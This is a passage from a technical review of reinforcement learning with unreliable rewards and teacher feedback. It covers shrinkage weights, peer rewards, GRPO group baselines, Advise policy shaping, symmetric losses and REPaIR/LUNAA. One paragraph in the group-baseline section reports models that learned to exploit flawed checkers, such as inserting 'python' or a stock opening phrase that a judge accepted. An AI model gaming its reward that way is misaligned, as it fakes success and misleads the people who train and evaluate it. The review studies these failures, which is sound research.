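The threshold is easy to cross by accident because it depends on the number of actions. A trust of 0.2 preserves the ranking when there are ten actions and the threshold is 0.1, but reverses it when there are four and the threshold is 0.25.

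Even with a perfect critic, a learner that replaces every action's value with the average of the other actions' true values still picks D, as the column for accurate reports shows. The learner should use the critic's estimate for an action directly if it is sound, and use the average of the others only if it isn't. The rule is therefore useful only when the learner trusts some actions' values more than others.

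### How much weight to keep on the report

Statistics gives a standard answer to how much trust the report deserves, provided that its error and the replacement's error are independent and each averages zero. Let E be the mean squared error of the report and M that of the replacement. The corrected value then has a mean squared error of:

t²E + (1 − t)²M

Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives the best weight:

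t = M / (E + M)

Suppose the report's error is 0.68 and the replacement's is 0.02, on a wider scale than the bandit's. The weight on the report is 0.02 / 0.70, or about 0.03, so the report has almost no effect on the combined estimate. If the replacement's error is 0.65 instead, the weight is 0.65 / 1.33, or about 0.49. Combining the two then reduces the error to 0.33, about half the error of either alone.

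The learner loses most of that gain if it is overconfident in the replacement. If it believes the replacement's error is 0.02 when the error is actually 0.65, it still gives the report a weight of 0.03, and the corrected value has an error of 0.61.

Real differences between the actions' values contribute to the replacement's error. In the bandit, the average of the other three actions' true values differs from D's true value by 0.4. Over all four actions, such averages have a mean squared error of about 0.12. The error can realistically be close to zero only if the suspect action is nearly interchangeable with the others.

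The same formula explains why random error never justifies reversing the ranking. Suppose true values vary from action to action with variance σ², and every report has independent noise with variance ε². The average of the other K − 1 reports then has a mean squared error of (Kσ² + ε²) / (K − 1), and the best weight on an action's own report works out as:

t = (Kσ² + ε²) / (Kσ² + Kε²)

The best weight is above 1/K whenever the actions differ. For example, with four actions and both variances at 0.09, it is 0.625. Setting a learner's trust below 1/K for every action therefore implicitly assumes that the reports are systematically wrong.

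With this weight, the ranking formula multiplies each report by σ² / (σ² + ε²) and adds the same constant to every action. The model in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* gives the same factor for moving a prediction towards the average. The method estimates σ² from earlier data that contain both predictions and observed rewards. A learner with corrupted feedback may have no reliable rewards for this estimate, so it would need an independent check of how large its errors are.

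Statisticians have known since the 1950s that moving estimates towards a common value can make them more accurate. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) describes the best-known result, Stein's paradox. When someone estimates three or more averages from noisy observations, moving all the estimates towards a shared target lowers the total expected squared error. *Designing Instance-Level Sampling Schedules via REINFORCE with James-Stein Shrinkage* (2025) applies the idea across prompts rather than actions. It moves each prompt's average reward towards the batch average, and moves it further when the prompt has few attempts or the prompts are similar.

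The guarantee covers the total error, which isn't what the learner most needs to reduce. The adjustment lowers the estimate for an unusually good action, and the error in that estimate may grow even as the total falls. If all reports are equally noisy, the adjustment doesn't change which action looks best. It can when some reports are noisier than others, because the learner moves the noisier ones further towards the average.

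Errors may also be correlated. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model that wrote eight answers to each of nearly 25,000 mathematics problems. Automatic checkers compared the answers with the correct ones. The checkers' errors on answers to the same problem had a correlation of 0.53. By a standard formula from survey sampling, eight answers with that correlation are equivalent to 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53), or about 1.7, independent ones.

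The correlation was strong for fractions, square roots and symbolic expressions, and close to zero for answers that only needed a unit or percent sign removed. Averaging several answers with square roots can therefore reproduce the checker's mistake. Xin warns that the figure may partly reflect differences in difficulty between problems, which can produce a correlation even when errors within each problem are independent.

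### Other substitutes for a distrusted report

Several methods give a distrusted signal less weight but replace it with something other than the values of alternative actions. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) studies agents that learn partly from experience imagined with a learned model of their environment. The agent estimates how much to trust each imagined step, and during training the critic's estimate replaces the distrusted share of the return. The paper proves that if the trust weights don't depend on the value being learned, they affect how fast the critic learns but not the values it converges to. It also bounds the remaining error, assuming the critic is already accurate.

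When choosing between courses of action, the same method uses zero as the fallback, so that a doubtful plan can't win because of the critic's estimate alone. This would also work in case 1, where D would get 0 and the learner would pick A. But zero is cautious only if the alternatives are worth more. If all rewards were penalties between −1 and 0, the suspect action would look best.

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to entire reward sources. They trained language models with one reward for correct answers and another for short ones. When they added the two rewards together, models often gave short, wrong answers. In their method, they first train the model briefly on each reward separately and trust the one that changes its behaviour least. They then give credit for the other reward only when the trusted one is satisfied. With this method, Qwen3-4B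 solved 58.1% of problems within four attempts, compared with 22.0% when the rewards were added.

A learner can also look for better evidence about the same action. It can estimate the action's average reward from many reports, as in *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), but averaging can't help in case 1, where every report on D is 0.9. It can also consult other evaluators, as in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where the learner averages several evaluators' scores for the action it took, weighted by its trust in each. In one test, 80% of the evaluators penalised a simulated hopping robot for moving, and the learner reduced its trust in them by checking whether effort led to forward movement.

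Adding a second evaluator can solve case 2, which using other actions' values can't. If the second evaluator correctly reports 0.8 for A and the learner trusts it enough, A ranks first again.

### Subtracting other feedback

Some methods subtract feedback on other actions instead of using it as a replacement. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision*, call the result a peer reward. For each report, the learner draws a second report at random from all states and actions and subtracts it:

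peer reward = report − ξ × random report

The constant ξ controls the size of the subtraction and is 1 in the analysis of rewards with two possible values. The method is meant to work without knowledge of the error rates. The peer reward averages (1 − e₁ − e₀) times the true reward, plus a constant, where e₁ and e₀ are again the rates at which true 1s and true 0s are flipped. As long as 1 − e₁ − e₀ is positive, Q-learning with peer rewards converges to the best policy.

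With both error rates at 0.4, for example, the average reports for successes and failures are still only 0.2 apart after the subtraction. The variance, meanwhile, roughly doubles, from 0.24 to 0.49 if half of all reports are 1s. The subtraction also doesn't change the ranking, because it lowers every action's average by the same amount. In case 1, where the average report is 0.675, D still ranks first with 0.225 and A second with 0.125.

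Wang, Guo and colleagues acknowledge the extra variance but argue that peer rewards have two advantages: the leftover constant is smaller when error rates are high, and the subtraction breaks ties between states with equal rewards. In their measurements, ties fell from 5.6% of cases to 0.3%, while correct cases rose from 54.6% to 58.0% and incorrect ones from 39.8% to 41.7%. Among the cases that weren't ties, the proportion correct rose only from 57.8% to 58.2%. The subtraction seems to have settled ties without making the ordering much more accurate.

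In a task of variable length, the subtraction can also remove the incentive to keep going, because a random report cancels the average reward per step. A smaller ξ would keep some of that incentive.

Language-model training often uses a group baseline, which subtracts the average reward for several responses to the same prompt from each response's reward. Here the prompt is the state and each complete response is an action. GRPO, described earlier, subtracts the average of the whole group, while REINFORCE Leave-One-Out subtracts the average of the other responses, as *Back to Basics* (2024) explains. The replacement rule uses the same leave-one-out average, but with the opposite sign. GRPO and REINFORCE Leave-One-Out use their averages to make updates less noisy, rather than to estimate what the judged response is worth.

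If a judge adds 0.3 to every score in a group, the group average also rises by 0.3, so subtracting the average removes the error. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) shows algebraically that, in general, each response keeps its own error minus the group's average error. An error on one response therefore affects all the others. Suppose only the first of four responses is correct, but the checker also accepts the second.

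| Response | True reward | True reward minus average | Reported reward | Report minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.5 |

The false acceptance reduces the correct response's credit by a third and doubles the penalty on the two responses that the checker correctly rejected. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) calls this a structural weakness of the method. It separately estimates how reliable the scores are and uses this estimate to limit the influence of poorly supported scores on the baseline and to shrink updates when the group as a whole is unreliable.

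### When a group baseline is enough

Group baselines handle some errors well. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers. If error rates are the same for every response, subtracting the group average removes the constant that false acceptances add and leaves the true signal multiplied by J, which is called D in the error-rate correction. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show in *Rate or Fate?* that the sign of J then determines whether training moves in the right direction on average.

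Rewards with the same J can lead to different results. In code-generation experiments that Gupta and Joshi summarise, a model scored 20.8 with accurate rewards. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. The gap is small, but it is in the same direction as in the bandit, where overrating a bad action did more damage.

It also matters whether errors affect entire groups or single responses. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested both in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. According to Gupta and Joshi, reversing every reward in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation score within two points of training on clean rewards, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

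Groups in which every response deserves the same reward may explain part of the difference. If all eight responses are correct and the checker rejects all of them, their rewards are still equal and the group has no effect on training. If the checker instead reverses each reward independently with 10% probability, there is a 57% chance that at least one changes, and the model is then trained to favor some responses over others that deserve the same reward. Such groups are common. In Xin's data, about 65% of groups had the same verdict on all eight responses.

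The most damaging errors are false acceptances that the model can learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a checker accepted any response containing the word "python". After training with this checker, the model solved 0.6% of problems on its first attempt, compared with 85.6% after training with an accurate checker. In another experiment, the judge was a language model that could be fooled by stock opening phrases, and 94% of the trained model's outputs were "Thought Process:".

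Comparing responses within a group encourages this. When one wrong response contains the trigger and seven don't, it scores above the average, so the model uses the trigger more often. Once every response contains the trigger, they all get the same reward, so there are no differences left to push the model back. This may be why some failures persist. In one surveyed study, five of ten training runs collapsed on a set of mathematics problems, mostly into empty answers that had become fixed within about 170 steps.

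### Moving credit between responses or steps

A separate grader can supply some of the information that a group baseline lacks. In *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Xiaomi's MiMo models to fix and extend software. Tests gave each attempt a reward of 1 or 0, so every passing attempt at a task got the same credit, regardless of code quality. They added a model that inspects all the attempts together, runs extra checks where needed and ranks the ones that passed. The method then moves credit from the lower-ranked passing attempts to the higher-ranked ones.

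Suppose three of four attempts pass. After subtracting the group average, each pass has a credit of 0.25 and the failure has −0.75. If the grader gives the passes weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, their credits become 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. The method then multiplies all three by 1.5 to restore their original total of 0.75, giving 0.375, 0.1875 and 0.1875. Restoring the total seems to matter, because when Dong and colleagues reduced the credits without doing so, the penalties outweighed the rewards, attempts quickly grew longer, and test results became unstable.

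The method has a limit similar to the replacement rule's. A correct attempt that the tests reject gets no credit back, because only passing attempts share credit. A wrong attempt that passes keeps some positive credit unless the grader confirms that it used a leaked or outside answer, which reduces its reward to zero. The method also relies entirely on the grader to identify which passing attempts deserve less credit, because the other attempts' rewards are all 1 or 0.

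"Reward redistribution" usually means dividing a delayed reward among the earlier steps of the same attempt, not replacing distrusted feedback with other actions' values. *RREDCoT* (2026) does this for segments of a language model's reasoning, building on an older method, RUDDER. If a step raises the expected final reward from 0.2 to 0.9, it receives 0.7 immediately, so the learner doesn't have to wait until the end to find out which step mattered. RUDDER keeps the total reward for an attempt the same, so if a checker falsely gives a failed attempt a reward of 1, its steps still receive a total of 1, and redistribution changes only which of them the learner reinforces most.

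## Moving probability from the judged action to its alternatives

The replacement rule changes the estimated value of a suspect action, whereas policy shaping leaves the values alone and changes how likely the learner is to choose each action. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) introduced the method with an algorithm called Advise, in which a teacher sometimes labels the learner's last action "right" or "wrong". Advise uses the labels to estimate how likely each action is to be the best one in that state, then combines this estimate with what the learner has found out from the environment's reward. If the learner thinks the teacher is usually wrong, an approval makes the approved action less likely and all the others more likely.

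### Labels as evidence

An older approach, reward shaping, turns each label into a number and adds it to the reward, so the learner tries to collect approval as well as complete the task. Griffith and colleagues found that a learner playing Frogger, a game about crossing a busy road, could get stuck in endless loops if an approval was worth more than 1 point and labels were rare or inconsistent. In Pac-Man, the learner moved back and forth between neighbouring squares until the ghost came close.

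Advise treats a label as evidence about which action is best. Repeated approvals can therefore make the learner more certain about an action without increasing that action's value.

The formula follows from a simple model of the teacher. The model assumes that exactly one action is best, that every action is equally likely to be the best before any labels arrive, and that each label is right with probability p, independently of the others. (The paper writes this probability as C, which also names an action in the four-action bandit.) If A is the best action, an approval of A has probability p and an approval of any other action has probability 1 − p. For disapprovals, the two probabilities swap.

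Multiplying the probabilities of all the labels shows how well they fit the hypothesis that A is best. An approval and a disapproval of the same action together contribute p(1 − p) whichever action is best, so they cancel out. Only the net approval n matters, meaning the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals. This gives the formula that Griffith and colleagues use:

weight of an action = p^(its own n) × (1 − p)^(sum of n over the other actions)

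Dividing every weight by (1 − p) raised to the sum of all net approvals doesn't change their proportions, and leaves a simpler version:

weight of an action = (p / (1 − p))^n

Advise multiplies each action's weight by the probability the learner's own policy assigns to that action, then rescales the results to add up to one. This is the correct way to combine two sources if their errors are independent.

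The labels still act a little like a numerical bonus. If the learner picks actions with probability proportional to exp(value / 0.2), as in an earlier example, multiplying by these weights is the same as adding 0.2 × log(p / (1 − p)) to an action's value for each net approval, or about 0.28 when p = 0.8. But the learner adds this bonus only when choosing an action, so it never enters the learned values or spreads to the earlier actions that led to that choice.

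### One approval from a distrusted teacher

Suppose a teacher is right only 20% of the time and approves action A once. A then has a weight of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and every other action has a weight of 1. The table combines these weights with a learned policy that prefers A.

| | Learned policy | Label alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
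| D | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.14 |

The label is evidence against A but doesn't distinguish between B, C and D, so their probabilities stay in the ratio 3:2:1 from the learned policy. The learner switches to B because that policy already gave B a higher probability than C or D. Without the learned policy, it would have to guess among the three.

Disapproval from the same teacher is more informative because it points to a single action instead of ruling one out. It raises A's weight to 4, so the label alone gives A a probability of 4/7, or about 0.57.

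An approval from a teacher who is right 20% of the time has the same effect as a disapproval from one who is right 80% of the time. Advise therefore reverses labels automatically when p is below 0.5, much as error-rate correction reverses numerical rewards. At p = 0.5, every weight is 1, so the labels have no effect.

### More than one good action

Griffith and colleagues also give a formula that doesn't limit the number of good actions. It treats each action separately and starts from a 50% chance that the action is good:

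probability that an action is good = pⁿ / (pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ)

Cederborg and colleagues used this version with human teachers. In the example, it gives A a probability of 0.2 and leaves the others at 0.5. Combining these with the learned policy gives the four actions probabilities of 0.21, 0.39, 0.26 and 0.13. The learner still switches to B, but less decisively.

In this version, approval of A isn't evidence about whether B is good. Probability still moves between them, but only because the learner has to choose one action. Under the separate formula, even unlimited praise from a trusted teacher can at most double an action's weight relative to an action without labels, because it can only raise the action's probability of being good from 0.5 to 1. Enough criticism, however, can bring the weight close to zero.

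The assumption of a single best action matters most when two actions are about equally good. Suppose a teacher whose labels are right 80% of the time considers both A and B good. After ten labels on each, A has eight approvals and B has seven, so their net approvals are 6 and 4. This one-label difference leads Advise to give A 4² = 16 times the weight of B. The separate formula gives both actions a probability above 0.99.

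If A and B are equally valuable, choosing between them arbitrarily loses no reward. But if A is worth 0.8 and B 0.7, as in the bandit, the extra approval could just as easily go to B. The labels would then outweigh a correct but modest preference for A in the learned policy.

Griffith and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by changing the games. Where a state had several best actions, they subtracted 10 points from all but one of them. Designers of real tasks usually can't change the task to fit the formula.

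### Errors in the model of the teacher

Advise raises p / (1 − p) to the power of the net approval, so mistakes about p compound. Suppose a teacher is right 80% of the time but the learner's trust, its estimate of p, is 0.2. After eight approvals and two disapprovals of the best action, the learner divides that action's weight by 4⁶ = 4,096. If trust is 0.55, the learner multiplies the weight by about 3.3, which is too cautious but in the right direction.

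Trusting a useless teacher too much is also dangerous. If labels are random, the net approval after 100 labels is typically around 10 or −10. With trust at 0.8, a net approval of 10 multiplies an action's weight by about a million.

A single value of p also can't describe a teacher who is reliable about some actions and wrong about others. As in case 1 of the bandit, suppose D is the worst action but the teacher always approves it, while 80% of the labels on the best action, A, are correct. After ten labels on each, D has 10 net approvals and A has 6, which gives D 256 times the weight of A. Even if the learned policy makes A four times as likely as D, the combined policy makes D 64 times as likely as A.

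The problem arises partly because Advise treats ten repetitions of one mistake as ten independent pieces of evidence. A learner could count identical labels on the same action only once, but it would then lose the benefit of repetition when errors are random.

The learned policy must also be independent of the teacher. In the experiments with Advise, the environment gave an accurate reward, and the teacher's labels mainly helped the learner find good actions sooner. If the learned policy came from the same corrupted feedback, Advise would count the same errors twice.

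### Tests with simulated teachers

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on a five-by-five Pac-Man board with one ghost and a four-by-four Frogger board with two cars. A win added 500 points and a loss subtracted 500. They marked the best action in every state by hand, then varied how often a simulated teacher gave a label and how often the label was right.

The table compares Advise with three methods that turn labels into numbers. Reward shaping adds the numbers to the reward, action biasing adds them to the action values only when the learner chooses an action, and control sharing sometimes lets the labels alone determine the choice. A score of 0 means no improvement over learning without a teacher, and 1 is the maximum possible. Each cell gives the Pac-Man score and then the Frogger score, averaged over 500 runs of 300 games.

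| Teacher's labels | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On every action, always right | 0.77 / 0.45 | 0.58 / 0.16 | 0.34 / 0.07 | 0.54 / 0.11 |
| On 10% of actions, always right | 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.16 / 0.04 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.14 / 0.03 |
| On 50% of actions, 80% right | 0.13 / 0.22 | 0.25 / 0.09 | −0.18 / 0.01 | 0.17 / 0.05 |
| On every action, 55% right | −0.01 / 0.02 | −0.33 / 0.05 | −2.87 / −0.32 | −0.47 / 0 |

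(The paper's own table attaches the settings for rare and unreliable labels to the wrong columns. The rows here follow its text.)

Advise was the only method that never fell clearly below the baseline. With labels that were right 55% of the time, it performed almost the same as the baseline, because each label changed an action's weight by a factor of only 1.22. The comparison favours Advise, though, because it was given the teacher's true accuracy while the other methods kept settings tuned for perfect labels. Action biasing still did better than Advise in Pac-Man when labels were 80% right.

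On a larger Frogger board, with 33,360 labelled states, Advise still learned faster than the baseline, but the other three methods had almost no effect with their old hand-tuned settings. Advise needed no adjustment because a teacher's accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the board.

In another test, the teacher was right 80% of the time, but the learner's trust didn't match that accuracy. A trust of 0.55 removed most of the benefit, while a trust of 1 made learning faster than the correct value of 0.8. With a trust close to 1, almost all the weight goes to the action with the highest net approval, which works if each state gets enough labels for the majority to be right. But if a state's only label is false, the learner can rule out the best action. Griffith and colleagues therefore recommend the closest overestimate of the true accuracy, although a shorter version of their paper recommends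 an estimate as close as possible.

In that test, both estimates and every teacher's accuracy were at least 0.5. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, included less accurate teachers. Their simulated teachers in Pac-Man were right between 20% and 90% of the time, and each labelled about a fifth of the actions. When the learner assumed that every teacher was right 80% of the time, its performance suffered severely if that was wrong.

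Yamagata and colleagues then had the learner estimate each teacher's accuracy during training, from the labels and its own learned policy. *Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback* (2019) had proposed a similar extension of Advise. With eight teachers, the estimates converged to the true values, and the learner did better than with a fixed trust of 0.8 or with no teacher. In single-teacher tests, a teacher who was right 20% of the time helped about as much as one who was right 80% of the time. The method averages a teacher's accuracy over all states, so it would still fail to detect a teacher who is wrong only about D. Yamagata and colleagues suggest estimating accuracy separately for groups of states in future work.

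Advise also stores labels separately for each state, so a label in one state doesn't help in a similar one. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces* (Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz) instead trains a neural network to predict feedback in states without labels. In simulation, this method matched or outperformed the methods it was compared with on average.

### Tests with people

In the Pac-Man study by Cederborg and colleagues, all 26 volunteers judged the same recorded moves, so differences in learning came from their labels. The learner used the separate formula, with trust fixed at an assumed value of 0.7. It combined the labels with Q-learning, which always solved these boards eventually, so the average score over 1,000 games mainly reflects how fast it learned.

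The volunteers first labelled moves as correct or bad without further guidance. Half then received strict instructions to press "correct" only when sure that the move was the best one, and "bad" whenever Pac-Man could have done better. The other half received lenient instructions to approve reasonable moves and criticise only serious mistakes. Both groups then judged mirror images of the earlier videos.

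| Source of labels | Average score, board 2 | Average score, board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher with one winning strategy | 444 | 372 |
| People with strict instructions | 447 | 371 |
| People with lenient instructions | 459 | 410 |
| People without further guidance | 462 | 413 |

People with strict instructions helped about as much as the simulated teacher, while people who approved of reasonable moves helped more. This fits the idea that labels are more useful when they leave several good strategies open, at least with a formula that allows several good actions. But the instructions also told people how Pac-Man would interpret silence, so strictness may not be the only cause. The paper's confidence intervals are narrow, between about 1 and 6 points for the human groups, but they are calculated as if 30 training runs with one person's labels were 30 separate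 samples, so they understate how much results could vary with different volunteers.

On average, the volunteers gave no label for 30% of the moves, and the learner did better when it counted silence as approval, even for volunteers who had been told that silence would mean disapproval. But many of the recorded moves came from games that the experimenters had won, and approving every move in the videos worked much better than criticising every move. Counting silence as approval could therefore fail with a learner whose moves are mostly bad.

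### A loss that uses the probability of other actions

Some training methods move probability between actions without a model of the teacher. *Symmetric Reinforcement Learning Loss for Robust Learning on Diverse Tasks* (Byun and Perrault, 2024) adapts such a method from classifiers trained on mislabelled data. Such a classifier normally minimises −log π, where π is the probability it gives to the labelled class. This penalty grows without limit as π approaches zero, so a false label on an unlikely class can cause a large change. The symmetric loss adds a "reverse" term that penalises the total probability of all the other classes. This total is 1 − π, so it can't exceed 1.

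In reinforcement learning, the action taken replaces the labelled class, and its advantage determines the size and direction of the update:

loss = advantage × [β(1 − π) − α log π]

The constants α and β set the weight of the ordinary and reverse terms. (The paper gives inconsistent signs for the reverse term when the advantage is negative. This version matches its description of the term's effect.)

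In A2C, a simple policy-gradient method, the extra term multiplies the whole update by α + βπ, where π is the action's probability, compared with 1 in the ordinary version. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, the factor is 0.6 for an action with a probability of 0.1 and 1.4 for one with a probability of 0.9. A false reward therefore has less effect than in ordinary A2C when the action is rarely chosen, and more when it is chosen often.

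Suppose the learned policy is again 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and A gets an advantage of −1. With a learning rate of 1, an ordinary A2C update changes the probabilities to 0.22, 0.41, 0.25 and 0.11. With both constants at 1, the symmetric loss changes them to 0.17, 0.45, 0.26 and 0.11. B gains the most because it was already the most likely alternative. The loss uses only the combined probability of the alternatives, not their estimated values, so it can't correct a learned policy that prefers the wrong alternative. It also can't reverse false feedback, because the factor is always positive.

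For PPO, the reverse term has even less effect. PPO's main term is −advantage × π / π_old, where π_old is the action's probability before the update, and the reverse term is advantage × (1 − π) / π_old. The two differ only by advantage / π_old, which doesn't depend on the new policy, so they have the same gradient. Symmetric PPO is therefore ordinary PPO with its policy loss multiplied by α + β. The paper's gradient formulas for positive advantages give the same result with the settings Byun and Perrault used throughout.

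Byun and Perrault tested symmetric versions of A2C and PPO on 22 Atari games, with accurate rewards and with 10% of rewards flipped between 0 and 1. Symmetric A2C beat ordinary A2C in 12 games without noise and 15 with it, while symmetric PPO beat ordinary PPO in 16 games without noise and 19 with it. With noise, the score in Ms. Pac-Man rose from 704 to 1,011, but the score in Frostbite fell from 509 to 23. Byun and Perrault attribute the larger gains with PPO to its normalisation of advantages, which changed the sign of more than 5% of them in Atari games. But the policy loss in symmetric PPO also had a total weight of 1.5 with accurate rewards and 10.5 with noisy ones. Ordinary PPO with the same weights might have improved as much, which makes the results harder to interpret.

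They also trained a language model to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model with obvious errors. The reward model gave one empty summary a score of 6.66, higher than the language model's average of 6.13 after training with symmetric PPO. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the language model's summaries to reference summaries 52.5% of the time after symmetric PPO and 43.3% after ordinary PPO, with standard errors of 2.4 and 3.8 points over four runs. α + β was only 0.7, so if the improvement is real, it may come from smaller policy updates.

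## Checking a teacher against learned action values

Policy shaping combines a teacher's labels with the learner's own policy but doesn't check one against the other. A learner with a critic can check whether each label fits the critic's learned ranking of the actions. It can also use the critic's judgement to replace labels it rejects. As in policy shaping, the learner's own knowledge must come from something other than the suspect feedback.

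### One test and one substitution

Suppose the critic has learned the true values of the four actions, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, from a reliable reward. Then a teacher whose labels are right 80% of the time approves D.

To test the label, the learner first needs a probability that D is a good action. The critic ranks D last but could be wrong, so suppose the probability is 10%. The teacher approves a good action with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.2. The probability that this approval is right is therefore:

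(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31

The learner's trust in this label falls from 0.8 to 0.31. If the teacher had approved A and the critic had given A a 90% chance of being good, trust in that label would have risen to 0.97. The learner can therefore give little weight to the teacher's label for D and still rely on the same teacher's label for A, which a single trust value doesn't allow.

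The learner replaces the label with the one that the critic's values imply. If it picks all four actions equally often, it earns 0.5 on average. D is worth 0.2, so its advantage is −0.3, and the learner changes the approval to a disapproval. If the teacher had advised taking D, the learner would substitute A, the action with the highest value.

Replacing suspect feedback protects the learner but may teach it nothing. If the feedback is a numerical reward in a bandit and the learner replaces it with the critic's own estimate, the update becomes Q ← Q + α(Q − Q). This leaves the estimate unchanged, as if the learner had ignored the reward. Replacing the feedback matters more when it steers the choice of action, because the learner then takes A instead of D.

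### Keeping, discarding or reversing each label

*Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2020) presents REPaIR, an early method of this kind. It is designed for robots that have an accurate but sparse reward and a less reliable source of step-by-step labels. REPaIR treats the reward as completely reliable from the start.

It doesn't use a critic's estimates for the test. Instead, it records the highest total reward of any episode in which the learner took a given action in a given state and received a given label. This best return is a crude and optimistic stand-in for an action value. For praise, trust is:

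(best return for this action − lowest best return) / (highest best return − lowest best return)

For criticism, trust is one minus this fraction. REPaIR keeps a label if its trust is at or above an upper threshold, reverses it if its trust is at or below a lower threshold, and discards it otherwise. Suppose the best returns range from −20 to 80, and one action's best return is 60. Praise for that action has a trust of 0.8, and criticism of it has a trust of 0.2. The thresholds for policy shaping are 0.05 and 0.35, so REPaIR would keep the praise and discard the criticism.

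In the simulated task, the learner had to put four objects in one bin and two in another. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues varied the share of states with correct labels and added REPaIR to policy shaping and to versions of control sharing and action biasing. They ran each method with REPaIR at a fixed trust setting of 0.8, and without REPaIR at ten settings. Each cell in the table shows against how many of those ten settings REPaIR did significantly better, then against how many it did significantly worse.

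| States with correct labels | Policy shaping | Control sharing | Action biasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 / 4 | 7 / 2 | 7 / 2 |
| 20% | 6 / 0 | 7 / 2 | 7 / 1 |
| 40% | 10 / 0 | 8 / 0 | 10 / 0 |
| 60% | 5 / 3 | 0 / 4 | 3 / 4 |
| 80% | 5 / 2 | 0 / 4 | 3 / 3 |
| 100% | 6 / 3 | 3 / 5 | 1 / 6 |

The paper reports that REPaIR matched or improved performance at 100% of the quality levels for policy shaping and 83.33% for the other two methods. This summary is generous because it counts control sharing at 60% quality as a success, although REPaIR beat none of the ten settings there and lost to four.

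REPaIR helped most when the majority of labels were wrong, but a learner could also have ignored the teacher then. The paper reports an advantage over plain Q-learning only when at least 60% of states had correct labels, or 80% for control sharing. When every label was false, reversing them all would have produced perfect feedback, so REPaIR apparently failed to reverse many of them.

The researchers also tried REPaIR on a robot arm that had to find and grasp a cup at one of the positions in a four-by-four grid. A camera system approved moves towards the cup, but the gripper completely blocked its view in 25% of positions and partly blocked it in another 12.5%. The reward came from the gripper, which can't close fully around a cup. Over 40 episodes, the area under the learning curve averaged 1,788.3 with REPaIR, compared with 1,680.2 for policy shaping with a trust of 0.8 and 1,026.7 with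 a trust of 0.2. With only five runs of each, the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.44).

### Teachers who are wrong in certain states

People, like the blocked camera, can be wrong in some situations and right in others. *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Scherf, Turan and Koert, 2022) adapts REPaIR's test to advice. Its method, LUNAA, also treats the reward as reliable from the start. It calculates trust separately for each state and advised action, using the lowest of three scores.

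One score is the best return so far, on the same scale as in REPaIR. Another measures how consistent the teacher's advice is in each state. If the teacher recommended the same action in eight of the last ten pieces of advice for a state, that action scores (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6. An action recommended in half of them or fewer scores zero. The last score reflects signs of doubt, such as slow responses or more facial movement.

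LUNAA both tests the teacher's advice and sometimes replaces it. The learner rejects advice with a probability of one minus trust and follows its own Q-values instead. It also has a self-confidence value that rises with every episode. When this exceeds one minus trust, it becomes the probability of rejection, so the learner eventually relies on its own Q-values even if the advice has passed every test.

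Scherf and her co-authors first tested LUNAA in a small grid world, with a simulated teacher who was wrong in only one state. When the wrong advice varied, LUNAA, using only consistency and best return, learned faster than a learner without advice and one whose trust in the teacher declined over time. When the teacher always gave the same wrong advice, LUNAA did no better than the method with declining trust, and both were slower than learning without advice. Repeated advice passes the consistency test, and the best return can't reveal a mistake until the learner has tried a better action. With simulated signs of doubt added, at a 5% error rate, LUNAA learned faster than all three of these.

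Twenty-eight people then advised a robot that sorted objects into boxes. The correct box depended on weight, which only the robot could measure, but the objects and boxes had matching colours. People gave mostly good advice about approaching and grasping the objects, and much worse advice about which box to use. When trained on recordings of this advice, LUNAA learned significantly faster than the method with declining trust, even without using signs of doubt.

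Signs of doubt helped only with some mistakes, because a person who has misunderstood the task may not hesitate. When people knew that weight mattered but hadn't seen an object before, their median response time was 2.56 seconds, compared with 1.17 seconds for familiar objects. But when people wrongly assumed that colour mattered and received no feedback, they chose boxes slightly faster than they gave other advice (1.60 seconds compared with 1.81).

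### Combining an imperfect reward with imperfect corrections

REPaIR and LUNAA depend on an accurate reward, which designers often can't write. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduces ICoPro, which combines a rough reward, called a proxy reward, with occasional corrections from a person who sees a stretch of the agent's behaviour and names a better action. ICoPro doesn't assume that either signal is accurate. It weights them equally by default, but in a state with a correction, the person's choice takes precedence over the critic's.

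A margin loss adds each correction to the critic:

loss = max over a of [Q(s,a) + m(a)] − Q(s, corrected action)

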